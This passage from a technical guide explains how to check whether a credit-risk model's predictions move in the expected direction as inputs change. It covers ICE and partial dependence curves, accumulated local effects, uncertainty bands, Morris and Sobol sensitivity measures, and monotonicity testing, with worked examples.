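ICE curves start at different heights, since some applicants are riskier than others at any debt, and the differences in height can make differences in direction hard to see. Centring removes them by subtracting each curve's value at a reference point v₀, usually the lowest or highest value in the data:

centred ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, cᵢ) − f(v₀, cᵢ)

With v₀ at the lowest value, all the curves start at zero. They then spread apart, unless the model has no interactions involving this input, in which case they are identical.

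A report can then state the share of cases that move each way. For each case, the checker compares the model's output at the bottom and top of the range, then counts the rises, the falls and the changes too small to matter. In the loan example, 50% of cases rise and 50% fall. A curve may climb and come back down between the end points, so the checker should also look for steps in the wrong direction and record the largest.

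Checking each step separately can also miss a gradual fall. In the debt row of the lender's table, a violation is a fall of more than 2 points over a step of 10. The predicted risk for high earners with one late payment never falls by that much in a single step, but it falls by almost 11 points as debt rises from 0 to 80. The entry needs a second limit for the fall over the whole range.

To find out which cases go the wrong way, Goldstein and colleagues colour the curves according to a second input. In a neural network that predicted the quality of white wines, the PDP rose steadily with pH. The coloured curves showed that the predicted score followed this pattern for strong wines, but for many weak wines it fell before rising. The data contained no weak wines in the pH range where their curves rose, so that part was extrapolation.

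The direction of an input's effect can also depend on the time horizon. Langbein and colleagues simulated a treatment that protected patients at first and harmed them later. A random survival forest, which predicts survival at each moment, reproduced the reversal, but a standard Cox regression did not because it holds each input's effect on risk constant over time. For survival models, an entry in the table of expectations should therefore include a time, such as "at one year" or "at five years".

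### Combinations that never occur

The dots on ICE curves matter most when inputs are correlated, because changing one input alone can then produce a case unlike any in the records. Take the function

f = x1 − 5(x1 − x2)²

and suppose that x1 = x2 in all the data, with both spread evenly between 0 and 1. For every real case the squared term is zero and f equals x1. Along the data, then, the output rises with slope 1.

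The PDP looks different. The ICE curve of a case with x2 = c is v − 5(v − c)², and its slope is 1 − 10(v − c). At the case's real value, v = c, the slope is 1. It becomes negative once v exceeds c + 0.1. To average the curves, note that the mean of (v − c)² over all c between 0 and 1 is (v − 0.5)² + 1/12. Therefore

PDP(v) = v − 5(v − 0.5)² − 5/12

The slope of the PDP is 6 − 10v, so the curve falls when v is above 0.6. At v = 0.9, for instance, the average includes cases with x2 = 0.1, a combination that does not occur in the data, and the squared term lowers their output by 3.2. On an ICE plot, every dot would sit on a rising part of its curve, even where the PDP falls.

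This PDP still describes f accurately. A trained model poses a further difficulty, because nothing in the data determined how it should behave at the missing combinations. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) generated 200 cases in which x1 and x2 were nearly equal and the outcome was x1 + x2². A decision tree fitted to them had a badly distorted PDP, because the tree greatly overestimated the outcome in a corner with no data, where x1 is small and x2 is large. Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 fresh datasets. The networks explained roughly 97% of the variance, about as much as any model could, but many of their PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful.

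### Accumulated local effects

Apley's remedy, which he published in a journal with Zhu in 2020, is to change the input only slightly and only for cases that are already near the value in question. Adding up the small changes produces a curve of accumulated local effects (ALE):

1. Divide the input's range into K intervals with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K, usually so that each interval holds the same number of cases.
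2. For each case in an interval, run the model twice, once with the input at the interval's upper edge and once with it at the lower edge. Keep the case's other inputs as they are, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages, starting from the lowest interval. The running total at each edge is the height of the curve there.
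5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the cases.

As a formula, where n_j is the number of cases in interval j,

ALE(z_k) = Σ_{j = 1 to k} (1/n_j) × Σ_{cases i in interval j} [f(z_j, cᵢ) − f(z_{j−1}, cᵢ)] − constant

For f = x1 − 5(x1 − x2)², suppose three cases have x1 between 0.4 and 0.5, with x2 equal to 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48. Moving x1 from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the output by 0.07, 0.10 and 0.13, respectively. The average change is 0.10 over a width of 0.1, so the slope is 1.

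In general, for an interval from a to b, the difference for a case with x2 = c is

(b − a) − 5[(b − c)² − (a − c)²] = (b − a) × [1 − 5(a + b − 2c)]

If the cases are spread evenly, the average of c is the midpoint (a + b)/2 and the second term in the brackets is zero. Each interval then adds its own width to the ALE curve, so the curve has slope 1 throughout.

A simpler way to avoid unrealistic cases is to group the real cases by x1 and average the model's predictions in each group, but the resulting slope can reflect the effect of x2 rather than x1. For this function, the slope is also 1. If instead f = x2, the model ignores x1, but the average prediction still rises with slope 1 because cases with higher x1 also have higher x2. ALE gives a slope of zero, because moving x1 between the edges of an interval doesn't change the model's output for any case.

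| Curve for x1, when x1 = x2 in the data | f = x2 | f = x1 − 5(x1 − x2)² |
|---|---|---|
| PDP | Flat | Rises to 0.6, then falls |
| Average prediction at each value | Slope 1 | Slope 1 |
| ALE | Flat | Slope 1 |

Friedman rejected the average prediction for this reason in 2001, and Apley compares its error to leaving an input out of a regression. In the earlier example of y = x − 3z, the average prediction has a slope of −0.5 in x, while ALE and the PDP both have a slope of +1.

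ALE also takes less computation than a PDP. It needs two model runs per case however many intervals there are, whereas a PDP needs one per case for every grid value. With 30,162 records from the American census and a boosted-tree model of who earned more than $50,000, Apley's ALE plots took about 9 seconds each and the PDPs about 9 minutes. The two kinds of plot were nearly identical, so correlations between inputs had little effect on the PDPs for that model. Drawing both curves is a quick way to check whether such correlations matter in another model.

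### Choosing between the curves

Each entry in the lender's table concerns an application on which one figure changes and the others stay fixed. ICE curves test this directly, so the checker should start with them. An average is useful afterwards for describing the typical response.

A PDP is a reasonable average when the inputs are only weakly related. It can also be the right choice when they are strongly related, if the model may receive unusual combinations after deployment. Inouye and colleagues note that a checker sometimes wants to know how a model behaves outside its training data, for example on rare or hostile inputs. If an application with x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.2 might arrive, the fall in the PDP beyond 0.6 is a useful warning. ALE is the better average if such an application is impossible.

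The average prediction at each value shows association, such as whether applicants with more debt receive higher predictions. Reviewers sometimes want to know this, for instance when comparing the predictions that two groups of people receive. Because the curve shows association, it is flat for a suppressor variable. None of these curves shows a causal effect without further assumptions about how the data arose.

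### Where an ALE curve misleads

An ALE curve looks like the path one applicant would follow, but each interval is computed from different applicants, so when inputs interact, the full curve may not resemble any applicant's own. Suppose the applicants who earn 20 owe between 0 and 40, and those who earn 55 owe between 40 and 80. Every applicant's own curve for debt is a straight line, but the ALE curve climbs by 0.56 on the log-odds scale up to a debt of 40 and then drops by the same amount. A reader would wrongly conclude that moderate debt is the riskiest.

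Apley discusses a similar case, f = x1 × x2, where the two inputs are positively correlated and average zero. The PDP for x1 is flat, and the ALE curve is U-shaped. He argues that it is unclear which is more meaningful, and he advises against interpreting a single input's curve on its own when interactions are strong. ALE can also plot a pair of inputs as a surface. This surface leaves out each input's separate effect, so the prediction can rise even where the surface slopes down. In the census model, the surface dropped by 0.5 for 75-year-olds as their working week went from 35 to 80 hours. After adding the separate effect of hours, their log-odds of a high income rose by about 0.6.

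The intervals can cause errors too. Fritz's *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features* calls the choice of intervals crucial and notes that the estimated curve is a straight line within each one, so a jump inside an interval looks like a gentle slope. Wide intervals can even reverse the estimated direction. In the example with the squared term, the estimated slope in an interval is 1 − 10 × (midpoint − average of x2). If an interval runs from 0 to 0.5 but most of its cases lie near the bottom, with an average of 0.12, the estimated slope is −0.3 instead of 1. This is a risk with inputs such as income, because intervals that hold equal numbers of cases become very wide at the top of the range, and most of the cases in the last interval are near its lower edge.

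Narrow intervals reduce this error but leave few cases in each, so the averages become noisy. The noise also accumulates, because the curve's height at any point includes the errors from all the intervals below it. There is no standard number of intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses 20, and Apley used 500 for the much larger census data. A checker can redraw the curve with half and twice as many intervals and distrust any direction that changes.

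### Putting uncertainty bands on the curves

A band around a PDP can cover two kinds of uncertainty. If the lender only wants to know how its existing model behaves, the model is fixed and the uncertainty comes from averaging a limited number of cases. At each grid value, the standard error of the PDP is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by the square root of the number of cases.

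That standard error, however, is the wrong one for judging direction. Suppose the predictions for 100 applicants have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The PDP then has a standard error of 1.5 points at each value. If raising debt from 20 to 30 raises the applicants' predicted risks by amounts spread evenly between 1 and 3 points, the standard error of the average rise is only about 0.06 points. So the checker should calculate each case's change first and put the band around the average change. ALE already starts from such differences, and a checker can estimate its band by resampling the cases and redrawing the curve a few hundred times.

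The other kind of uncertainty comes from training. A model fitted to a different sample of borrowers might respond differently, and the modeller has to refit the model to find out. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) describes training k models on resampled data, computing a curve for each, and building an interval around the mean curve from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The resamples share cases, so the k curves vary less than curves from independent datasets would, and the method increases the variance estimate to compensate. This correction relies on strong assumptions that often fail in practice, but it still improves the estimate.

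Bands that include the refitting can be much wider. In an example from *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), a model predicts students' maths grades from their Portuguese grades and other inputs, and most of the uncertainty comes from the model rather than the averaging. The bands are widest for Portuguese grades below 8 and above 17, where more data would help.

A modeller can also check whether other models of about the same accuracy agree. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the PDPs of such models and uses resampling to put a band around the average. Like a PDP, this average can hide opposite trends, because curves that slope in opposite directions can cancel. Plotting each model's curve separately avoids this problem.

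The modeller can compute any of these curves from either the training data or held-back cases. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) tested both in simulations with several kinds of model. In theory, held-back cases avoid the bias that comes from using training data, but that bias was negligible in the simulations, and the larger number of training cases mattered more.

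Bands of this kind usually hold for one grid value at a time, so with 50 values, the band may miss the true curve at a few of them by chance. The bands also don't show whether the curve depends on unrealistic combinations of inputs. For example, with enough cases, the fixed-model band around the PDP of x1 − 5(x1 − x2)² shrinks to almost nothing, but the curve still falls when x1 is above 0.6.

Goldstein and colleagues offer a test of whether crossing ICE curves reflect a real interaction in the world or an accident of training. The modeller creates 19 artificial datasets in which the input has no interactions, trains the same kind of model on each, and mixes the real ICE plot in with the 19 others. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, that is evidence of an interaction, because a guess would succeed only 1 time in 20. The depression model's plot was easy to identify, but the wine model's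 was easy to confuse with another, so the evidence that pH really interacts with other properties of wine is modest. The trained network's predictions depend on that interaction whether or not it is real.

### How much the curves depend on the data and the model

An average curve depends on the reference cases as well as the model, and changing only the cases can reverse its direction. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that equals 1 when x1 and x2 have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If x2 is spread evenly between −1 and 3, the PDP for x1 is 0.25 at negative values and 0.75 at positive ones. If x2 is spread evenly between −3 and 1, the two values swap, so the curve falls instead of rising.

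They prove limits on such changes. If the model's output never exceeds B in absolute size, replacing the reference cases moves the PDP at any point by at most 2 × B × d, where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of cases. For a model that outputs probabilities, B is 1, so a shift with d = 0.1 can move the PDP by at most 20 percentage points at each debt. A rise of more than 40 percentage points between two debts would therefore still be a rise after the shift, but few real curves are that steep. A similar limit applies to the average prediction at each value, based on the distribution of the other inputs among cases with that value.

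For ALE the limit is 2 × L × (x − x_min) × d, where L is the steepest slope the model can have, x_min is the bottom of the range, and d is the largest such distance at any value of the input. The limit grows from left to right, as the accumulated errors do. It doesn't apply to decision trees, whose outputs jump and so have no steepest slope.

When the model changes and the cases stay the same, the PDP changes by at most the largest difference between the two models' outputs over all combinations of inputs, including unrealistic ones. The average prediction changes by at most the largest difference over realistic inputs. The limit for ALE depends on how much the models' slopes differ.

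In experiments with neural networks, Baniecki and colleagues left the models alone and altered the reference data, either with random noise or with a search algorithm that looked for the most damaging changes. On a diabetes dataset of 768 people, the search could usually change the curves drastically. On a synthetic dataset it often could not. PDPs were on average more stable than average predictions. (A dishonest developer can exploit weaknesses like these to build a model whose plots look harmless.)

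The team also damaged networks trained on six datasets by adding random noise to their weights, one layer after another. The PDPs and the average predictions changed considerably, but the ALE curves often changed much less. Baniecki and colleagues count this as a failure, because a description of a model ought to change when the model is badly damaged. This result is a reason not to rely on ALE alone, but it is only indirect evidence about direction checks, because the test measured how far the curves moved and not whether their directions reversed.

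### Searching for the most suspicious curve

A model with 20 inputs and 500 cases has 10,000 ICE curves, more than any reviewer will look at, and averages and shares can miss a handful of bad ones. The search by Inouye and colleagues scores each curve. For an input that should raise the output, it uses isotonic regression to find the closest curve that never falls, then measures the average squared distance between the two. If a curve passes through 10, 14, 12 and 16, the closest non-falling curve passes through 10, 13, 13 and 16, and the score is 0.5. The comparison must allow only the expected direction. If it also accepted curves that never rise, a curve that fell steadily when it should have risen would get a perfect score.

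Inouye and colleagues trained a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network on German loan applications. All three were about 62% accurate on test data, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one. The team then searched the curves of 100 randomly chosen applicants for each model's worst violation of monotonicity. The worst curves of the two tree-based models were nearly monotone, but the neural network's was far from monotone. The PDPs and ICE curves with the largest variance did not reveal the problem. People often choose which plots to look at by variance, but a large swing may be exactly what an expert expects.

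The search can also change several inputs together, such as an applicant's age and the size of the loan. It starts with the single worst input and then blends in others, two at a time. In one test, it found a curve with a score of 0.0016, while the best of 10,000 random combinations scored 0.0007.

Because this search looks for extremes, it can easily end up at combinations that no applicant has, such as a high income and social security benefits. Inouye and colleagues therefore estimate how common each combination is in the training data and cut the curves off where the combinations become too rare. Their estimate assumes a simple bell-shaped distribution, so a loan officer should still look at the worst curves and say whether such an applicant could exist.

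## Measuring sensitivity across the input space

A reviewer with 20 inputs to check will also want to know which move the predictions most. The size of a model's response to an input is its sensitivity to that input. Engineers and environmental scientists have long measured the sensitivity of simulators of rivers, crops and chemical reactions, and their methods work on any trained model that a reviewer can run repeatedly. But they use these methods mainly to rank inputs by importance, and such a ranking doesn't show the direction of each effect. The top-ranked input may move predictions in the right direction, in the wrong one, or in different directions for different cases. A report should therefore give size and direction in separate columns.

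### Gradients and finite differences

The gradient is the list of the model's slopes at one case, one for each input. In the loan model, the slope of the predicted probability p is the input's coefficient times p(1 − p). For the applicant with a predicted risk of 40%, p(1 − p) is 0.24. The slopes are +12 percentage points per late payment, −0.48 points per thousand of income and +0.72 points per thousand of debt, and all three signs match the lender's table.

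If the checker can't differentiate the model, a finite difference gives an approximate slope. It needs two model runs, which are two points on the applicant's ICE curve:

slope ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x)] / h

In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) recommend reporting f(x + h) − f(x) without dividing by h, where h is the step in one input and the other inputs stay fixed. This difference is the exact change in the prediction for that step, whereas people who read a gradient tend to extend the slope far beyond the point where it holds. For example, the applicant with no late payments, an income of 100 and no debt has a risk of 5%, and the slope there is 2.3 points per late payment. Extending that slope to ten late payments suggests a risk of about 27%, but the model predicts 88%.

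### When a real response looks like zero

The simplest reason a slope can appear to be zero is its units. The slope of −0.48 points per thousand dollars of income is −0.00048 points per dollar, which software that rounds to two decimals prints as zero. To compare inputs, the checker needs to change each one by a comparable amount, such as one standard deviation.

Saturation can also hide a response. An applicant with 10 late payments, an income of 20 and a debt of 80 has a predicted risk of 99.75%. Another thousand of debt raises it by less than 0.01 percentage points, because a probability can't exceed 100%. On the log-odds scale, the same change adds 0.03 for every applicant.

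The output of a tree-based model is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore consider derivatives unsuitable for tree models. If a tree splits debt at 25, the slope is zero for an applicant who owes 20, and raising the debt by 1 doesn't change the output either. Raising it by 10, as in the lender's table, crosses the split and changes the output.

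A larger step can miss changes in the output along the way. If f = x², a step from −0.5 to 0.5 gives a difference of zero, although the output falls and then rises. A large step can also end outside the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on values of x between −5 and 5, and steps of 1 that started above 4 gave erratic results. They suggest shortening steps that end outside the data, and provide a measure of how closely the model follows a straight line along a step.

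Differences with opposite signs can cancel when averaged over cases, just as ICE curves with opposite slopes can cancel in a PDP. One remedy is to fit a decision tree that divides the cases into groups with similar differences, then average within each group. The splits also show for which applicants the model responds in the unexpected direction.

### Why one central case is not enough

Many analysts compute differences only at a central case, such as an applicant with the average value of every input. Suppose again that half the applicants earn 20 and half earn 55, and that the loan model includes the interaction between income and debt. At the average income of 37.5, the slope for debt is 0.03 − 0.0008 × 37.5 = 0, so debt appears to have no effect even though it changes the model's output for every actual applicant.

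Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, made a geometric case against this practice. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible combinations fill a cube with one dimension per input. A case that starts at the centre and changes in one input can move at most ½. All the tested points therefore lie inside a ball of radius ½ that just touches the cube's faces. For an even number of inputs k, the ball's share of the cube is

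π^(k/2) / [2^k × (k/2)!]

The ball fills 79% of the input space for two inputs, about 0.25% for ten, and about one part in 40 million for twenty. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, add that the points don't even fill the ball, because they all lie on a cross through its centre. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) reports that about 96% of analyses in 2014 had this flaw.

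The volume argument somewhat overstates the problem for a model trained on records, because no practical number of runs could fill a ten-dimensional cube, and much of the cube may contain no real applicants. In practice, sweeps from a single case show every direction correctly if the model is additive, meaning that the response to one input doesn't depend on the others. Otherwise, the checker needs many starting points. ICE curves also change one input at a time, but they start from hundreds of real cases, so the objection applies much less to them.

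### Morris's elementary effects

Morris kept the one-input step but took it from many places, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991). The method works as follows:

1. Rescale each input to run from 0 to 1 and choose a few evenly spaced levels, such as four.
2. Pick a random combination of levels and run the model.
3. Change one input by a fixed step Δ and run the model again. Divide the change in the output by the change in the input, with its sign. The result is an elementary effect.
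4. From the new point, change another input in the same way, and continue in random order until every input has moved once.
5. Start again from another random combination. Analysts typically use between 10 and 50 such paths.

Each path takes k + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per input, so r paths take r(k + 1) runs. In *morris*, the manual page for a program that runs the method, Pujol and Weber strongly recommend rescaling when the inputs have different orders of magnitude.

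Suppose four paths give debt the effects +2, +1, −3 and 0. The signed mean is 0 because the positive and negative effects cancel. The mean of the absolute values is (2 + 1 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 1.5, so the model responds strongly to debt but in no consistent direction. The standard deviation, about 1.9, shows that the effect varies across the input space, either because the response to debt is curved or because debt interacts with another input.

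Morris used the signed mean and the standard deviation. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, added the absolute mean because cancellation could make an important input look negligible. They advise looking at both means to recover the direction, which needs no further runs, and state that if both are high, the effect always has the same sign. That is too strong. The effects +5, +5, +5 and −1 have a signed mean of 3.5 and an absolute mean of 4, both high, yet one effect is negative. All the sampled effects point the same way only if the two means are equal in size. Otherwise, the share of the total response that goes against the main direction is

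(absolute mean − size of signed mean) / (2 × absolute mean)

For these four effects the share is 0.5 / 8, or about 6%. For the effects +2, +1, −3 and 0, it is 50%.

Even when the means are equal, they describe only the sampled points. If the model responds in the wrong direction in a quarter of the input space, ten independent random steps will all miss that region about 6% of the time. If the region is a twentieth of the space, fifty steps will all miss it about 8% of the time.

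Morris's steps are also long. With four levels, the usual Δ is two thirds of the range, or about 53 for debts between 0 and 80. The loan officers suspect that applicants with no debt are riskier than those who owe 1, and a step that long could easily miss that drop in risk. Morris's method is good at finding the inputs that deserve a closer look, but the checker still needs sweeps to see the shape of the response.

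### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the variance of the output Y comes from each input. The two in common use are

first-order index: Sⱼ = Var(E[Y | Xⱼ]) / Var(Y)

total index: Tⱼ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xⱼ)] / Var(Y)

To calculate Sⱼ, one fixes input Xⱼ at one value and averages the output over the other inputs, repeats this for other values of Xⱼ, then divides the variance of those averages by the output's total variance. To calculate Tⱼ, one fixes all the other inputs and takes the variance of the output as Xⱼ varies, then averages that variance over many settings of the other inputs and divides by the same total variance. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) explains Sⱼ as the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if one could fix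 Xⱼ. Tⱼ is the fraction that would remain if one fixed all the other inputs.

Variance is an average of squared distances from the mean, and squaring removes the sign. Suppose the loan model's inputs are independent, with standard deviations of 1.5 late payments, 30 thousand of income and 20 thousand of debt. On the log-odds scale, each input contributes its squared coefficient times its variance:

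- late payments: 0.5² × 1.5² = 0.56, or 44% of the total
- income: (−0.02)² × 30² = 0.36, or 28%
- debt: 0.03² × 20² = 0.36, or 28%

Income and debt have equal shares but opposite directions. If a data error changed the income coefficient to +0.02, the model would penalise people for earning more, and all three shares would stay the same.

When the inputs are independent, the first-order index Sⱼ is calculated from the same averages that the PDP plots, so it is zero if the PDP is flat. The total index also counts interactions. In the example with incomes of 20 and 55, debt has a first-order index of zero on the log-odds scale, but its total index is about 9% if debt has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. A gap between the two indices means that the response to debt depends on another input, which is a reason to look for opposite directions. There may not be any, since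 an interaction can also make a rise steeper for some applicants than for others.

Software usually estimates Tⱼ from pairs of cases. It draws N random cases, replaces Xⱼ in each with a value from another random case, and runs the model on both versions. Half the average squared difference between the two outputs, divided by the total variance, estimates Tⱼ. A checker who saves the differences with their signs before they are squared, and notes whether Xⱼ went up or down, can count how often the output rose or fell as Xⱼ increased, without any extra runs.

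*Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) uses derivative-based measures instead, because Sobol indices can need many model runs. The usual version averages the squared slope, so, like a Sobol index, it doesn't show the direction of the effect. It is also zero for a tree model.

### Correlated inputs and chosen ranges

The usual Morris and Sobol procedures vary the inputs independently. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) lists independent inputs as a condition for Sobol indices. If the real inputs are correlated, these procedures evaluate the model on the same kind of unrealistic input combinations as a PDP does.

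Sampling from the real records avoids those combinations but changes what the indices mean. For example, if f = x2 and x1 always equals x2 in the data, knowing x1 determines the output, so the first-order index of x1 is 100% even though the model ignores x1. The total indices of x1 and x2 are both zero, because neither input can vary once the other is fixed, even though the model uses x2. With independent inputs, an input's total index can't be smaller than its first-order index, so a smaller total index is a sign of dependence.

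Researchers are still working out how to use such data. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) uses a fitted model to estimate first-order indices from existing records. It adds an index for how much predictive performance depends on having the input available. Vannucci found that the two indices give complementary information, but neither shows whether the output rises or falls as the input increases.

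The ranges matter too, even for the signed mean. In the loan model with the interaction, the average slope for debt is 0.03 − 0.0008 × average income. Sampling incomes evenly between 10 and 50 gives an average slope of +0.006, but widening the range to 10 to 150 reverses the direction, to −0.034, with the same model. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, also found the choice of ranges critical, and revised theirs repeatedly with specialists in each subject. For a direction check, it is safest to start each step from a real applicant and keep the step short, which is also the idea behind ALE.

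### Choosing a measure

The choice of method often makes little difference to how inputs are ranked. Newman and colleagues applied Morris, Sobol and several regression-based measures to two river simulators and a crop simulator. The rankings agreed closely, scoring 0.80 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The methods agreed less well on how much more important one input was than another. For dissolved phosphorus in a river, the total Sobol index rated one input about four times as important as another, while linear regression rated them equal. None of the rankings showed the direction of an input's effect. The regression produced signs, but its ranking used absolute values.

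Computing time matters more for a slow simulator than for most credit models, which can make thousands of predictions in seconds. *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025), a study of blood-cell production, started with Morris because the model had so many inputs, and describes the common practice of then computing Sobol indices for a smaller set of inputs. *Learning to Choose* (2026) recommends Morris for ten or more inputs when a full Sobol analysis would take too much computation. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) similarly describe using global measures to pick out the dominant inputs and curves for single cases to show what happens in the regions of interest.

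The measure should depend on the question, and the number of cases or paths should depend on how many model runs are feasible. In the table, k is the number of inputs.

| Question | Measure | Model runs | Example with 20 inputs | Shows direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does one applicant's prediction respond? | One finite difference per input | k + 1 | 21 | Yes |
| Does the direction hold across applicants? | Finite differences from n real cases, counted by sign | n(k + 1) | 10,500 for 500 cases | Yes |
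| Which inputs deserve a closer look? | Morris's signed and absolute means | r(k + 1) for r paths | 420 for 20 paths | Yes, on average |
| How much variance comes from each input, alone and through interactions? | Sobol first-order and total indices | N(k + 2) for N base cases | 22,000 for 1,000 base cases | No |

When runs are limited, the lender can use the Morris method to decide which inputs to sweep first, but a low score is no reason to drop an input from the direction check. Suppose one serial number in a thousand raises an application's predicted risk by 20 points, and predictions have a standard deviation of 15 points. The serial number then accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance and would be near the bottom of any ranking. Each affected application is still a violation, because the serial number should have no effect.

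## Testing for monotonicity and enforcing it

The lender expects predicted risk to rise with debt for every applicant, except at zero debt. A model is monotone in an input if its output never moves the wrong way as that input rises, whatever the other inputs are. Sweeps and elementary effects can find violations but can't rule them out. To do that, the lender needs either a proof or a model that is monotone by construction.

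### Monotonicity in one input and in several

A prediction function f is monotone increasing in debt if

f(a, c) ≤ f(b, c)

for all debts a < b in the chosen range and every setting c of the other inputs. For income, where the lender expects risk to fall, the inequality points the other way. If f has a slope everywhere, the rule means that the slope in debt is never negative. It gives the same answer for log-odds as for probabilities. A model that ignores debt also passes, since an output that never changes never falls.

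A model is monotone in a group of inputs, such as debt and late payments, if its output never falls when some of them rise and none fall. A model that is monotone in each input separately is also monotone in the group, because raising the inputs one at a time never lowers the output.

*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) also defines a stronger version of monotonicity for a single input, in which the other inputs may change in any way. A lender would almost never want this version, because the model would have to ignore everything except debt. Two applicants with the same debt would each need a predicted risk at least as high as the other's, so their predicted risks would have to be equal.

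Lenders also expect some inputs to count for at least as much as others, such as a payment that is 90 days late compared with one that is 30 days late. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call this pairwise monotonicity. In its strong form, adding to the count of more serious events must raise the output at least as much as adding the same number to the count of less serious ones, whatever the two counts are to begin with. The weak form requires this only when the two counts start out equal. Chen and Ye apply the weak form to recent and old late payments. A first recent late payment should count for at least as much as a first old one, but a tenth recent one may add less than a first old one.

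In a linear model, both forms require only that the more important input's coefficient be at least as large as the other's. More flexible models can break the strong form even if they are monotone in each input. Chen and Ye give an example with two kinds of late payment, where no borrower in the records has one of each.

| Payments 30–59 days late | Payments 60 or more days late | True risk | Risk in an additive model |
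|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0 | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 50% |

The additive model fits every history in the records exactly, and its output rises with both counts. But it rates a borrower with one late payment of each kind as riskier than a borrower with two of the more serious kind. The first borrower could lower their predicted risk from 50% to 40% by leaving the less overdue debt unpaid for another month.

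Chen and Ye prove that strong pairwise monotonicity creates a general difficulty for additive models. Suppose the output should rise with both counts, but the effect of the more serious one levels off completely at some point. Its slope there is zero, and the slope of the less serious count may never exceed it, so in an additive model the less serious count can have no effect anywhere. A model that needs both levelling off and strong pairwise monotonicity has to let the two inputs interact.

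### What random pairs can establish

A single pair of inputs can show that a model is not monotone. Sharma and Wehrheim illustrate this with a decision tree that sets the size of a loan based on the applicant's income and the length of their current contract. The tree correctly classifies all five people in its training data, and among those five, longer contracts never go with smaller loans. Yet an applicant with an income of 30 gets a high loan with a contract length of 9 and a medium loan with a contract length of 10.

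An average curve may not reveal such a pair, because rising curves can hide falling ones. Testing pairs directly avoids the averaging:

1. Draw a case at random from the records.
2. Draw two values of the input from the range in the table of expectations.
3. Run the model once with each value, keeping the other inputs fixed.
4. Count a violation if the output moves the wrong way by more than the tolerance in the table.

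If a share p of all such pairs violates the rule, the probability that n independent pairs include at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1%, this probability is 63% with 1,000 pairs and 95% with 3,000.

By the same formula, if n pairs contain no violation, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a rate of 3/n would produce no violations only about e^(−3), or 5%, of the time. So 3,000 pairs without a violation put the rate below 0.1% at that confidence level. A lender that scores 200,000 applicants a year, and compares each with one altered version drawn the same way, could still find up to 200 violations.

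The calculation requires independent pairs. Fifty pairs from each of 60 applicants also make 3,000, but if the model violates monotonicity for one applicant in 100, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 is such an applicant. Using a new applicant for each pair is better.

The rate also depends on how far apart the two values are. Suppose the predicted risk rises by 0.5 points per thousand of debt, except for a sudden drop of 2 points at a debt of 25. Only pairs that straddle 25 and are less than 4 apart show a fall, since over longer distances the rise outweighs the drop. If the checker draws both debts at random between 0 and 80, 0.25% of pairs violate the rule. About 1.3% do if the pairs are exactly 1 apart. None do with steps of 10, as in the lender's table, which is fine if the lender has decided such small dips don't matter.

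### Reporting violations

A violation rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. In *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, Kriuk (2026) moves an input slightly down and slightly up, discards cases where the output hardly changes, and calculates the share of the remaining cases that go the wrong way. Suppose the output should rise, and that out of 1,000 pairs it hardly changes in 900, rises in 60 and falls in 40. The violation rate is then 40% by this definition, but 4% of all pairs. The 40% figure is more informative about the direction of the response when there is one, and the 4% figure about how often applicants would be affected.

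The report should also give the size of the violations and where they occur. An entry for debt might read: "12 of 3,000 pairs violated the rule (0.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 0.7%). The median fall was 3 points and the largest was 7. Four falls crossed the approval cut-off. All 12 pairs had incomes above 90 and debts above 60, a combination found in only 14 training records." These details show that the problem is confined to a region with little data, whereas the rate alone could equally describe small dips scattered over all applicants.

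The checker should also save the violating pairs. Rerunning them on the next version of the model takes seconds, and a loan officer can judge whether such applicants exist.

### Searching for a counterexample

Random pairs are a poor way to find rare violations. Sharma and Wehrheim's directed search uses a simpler model as a guide:

1. Run the model under test on many inputs, mostly random ones, and record its predictions.
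2. Train a decision tree to imitate those predictions.
3. Translate the tree into logical formulas and have a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, find a pair on which the tree violates monotonicity.
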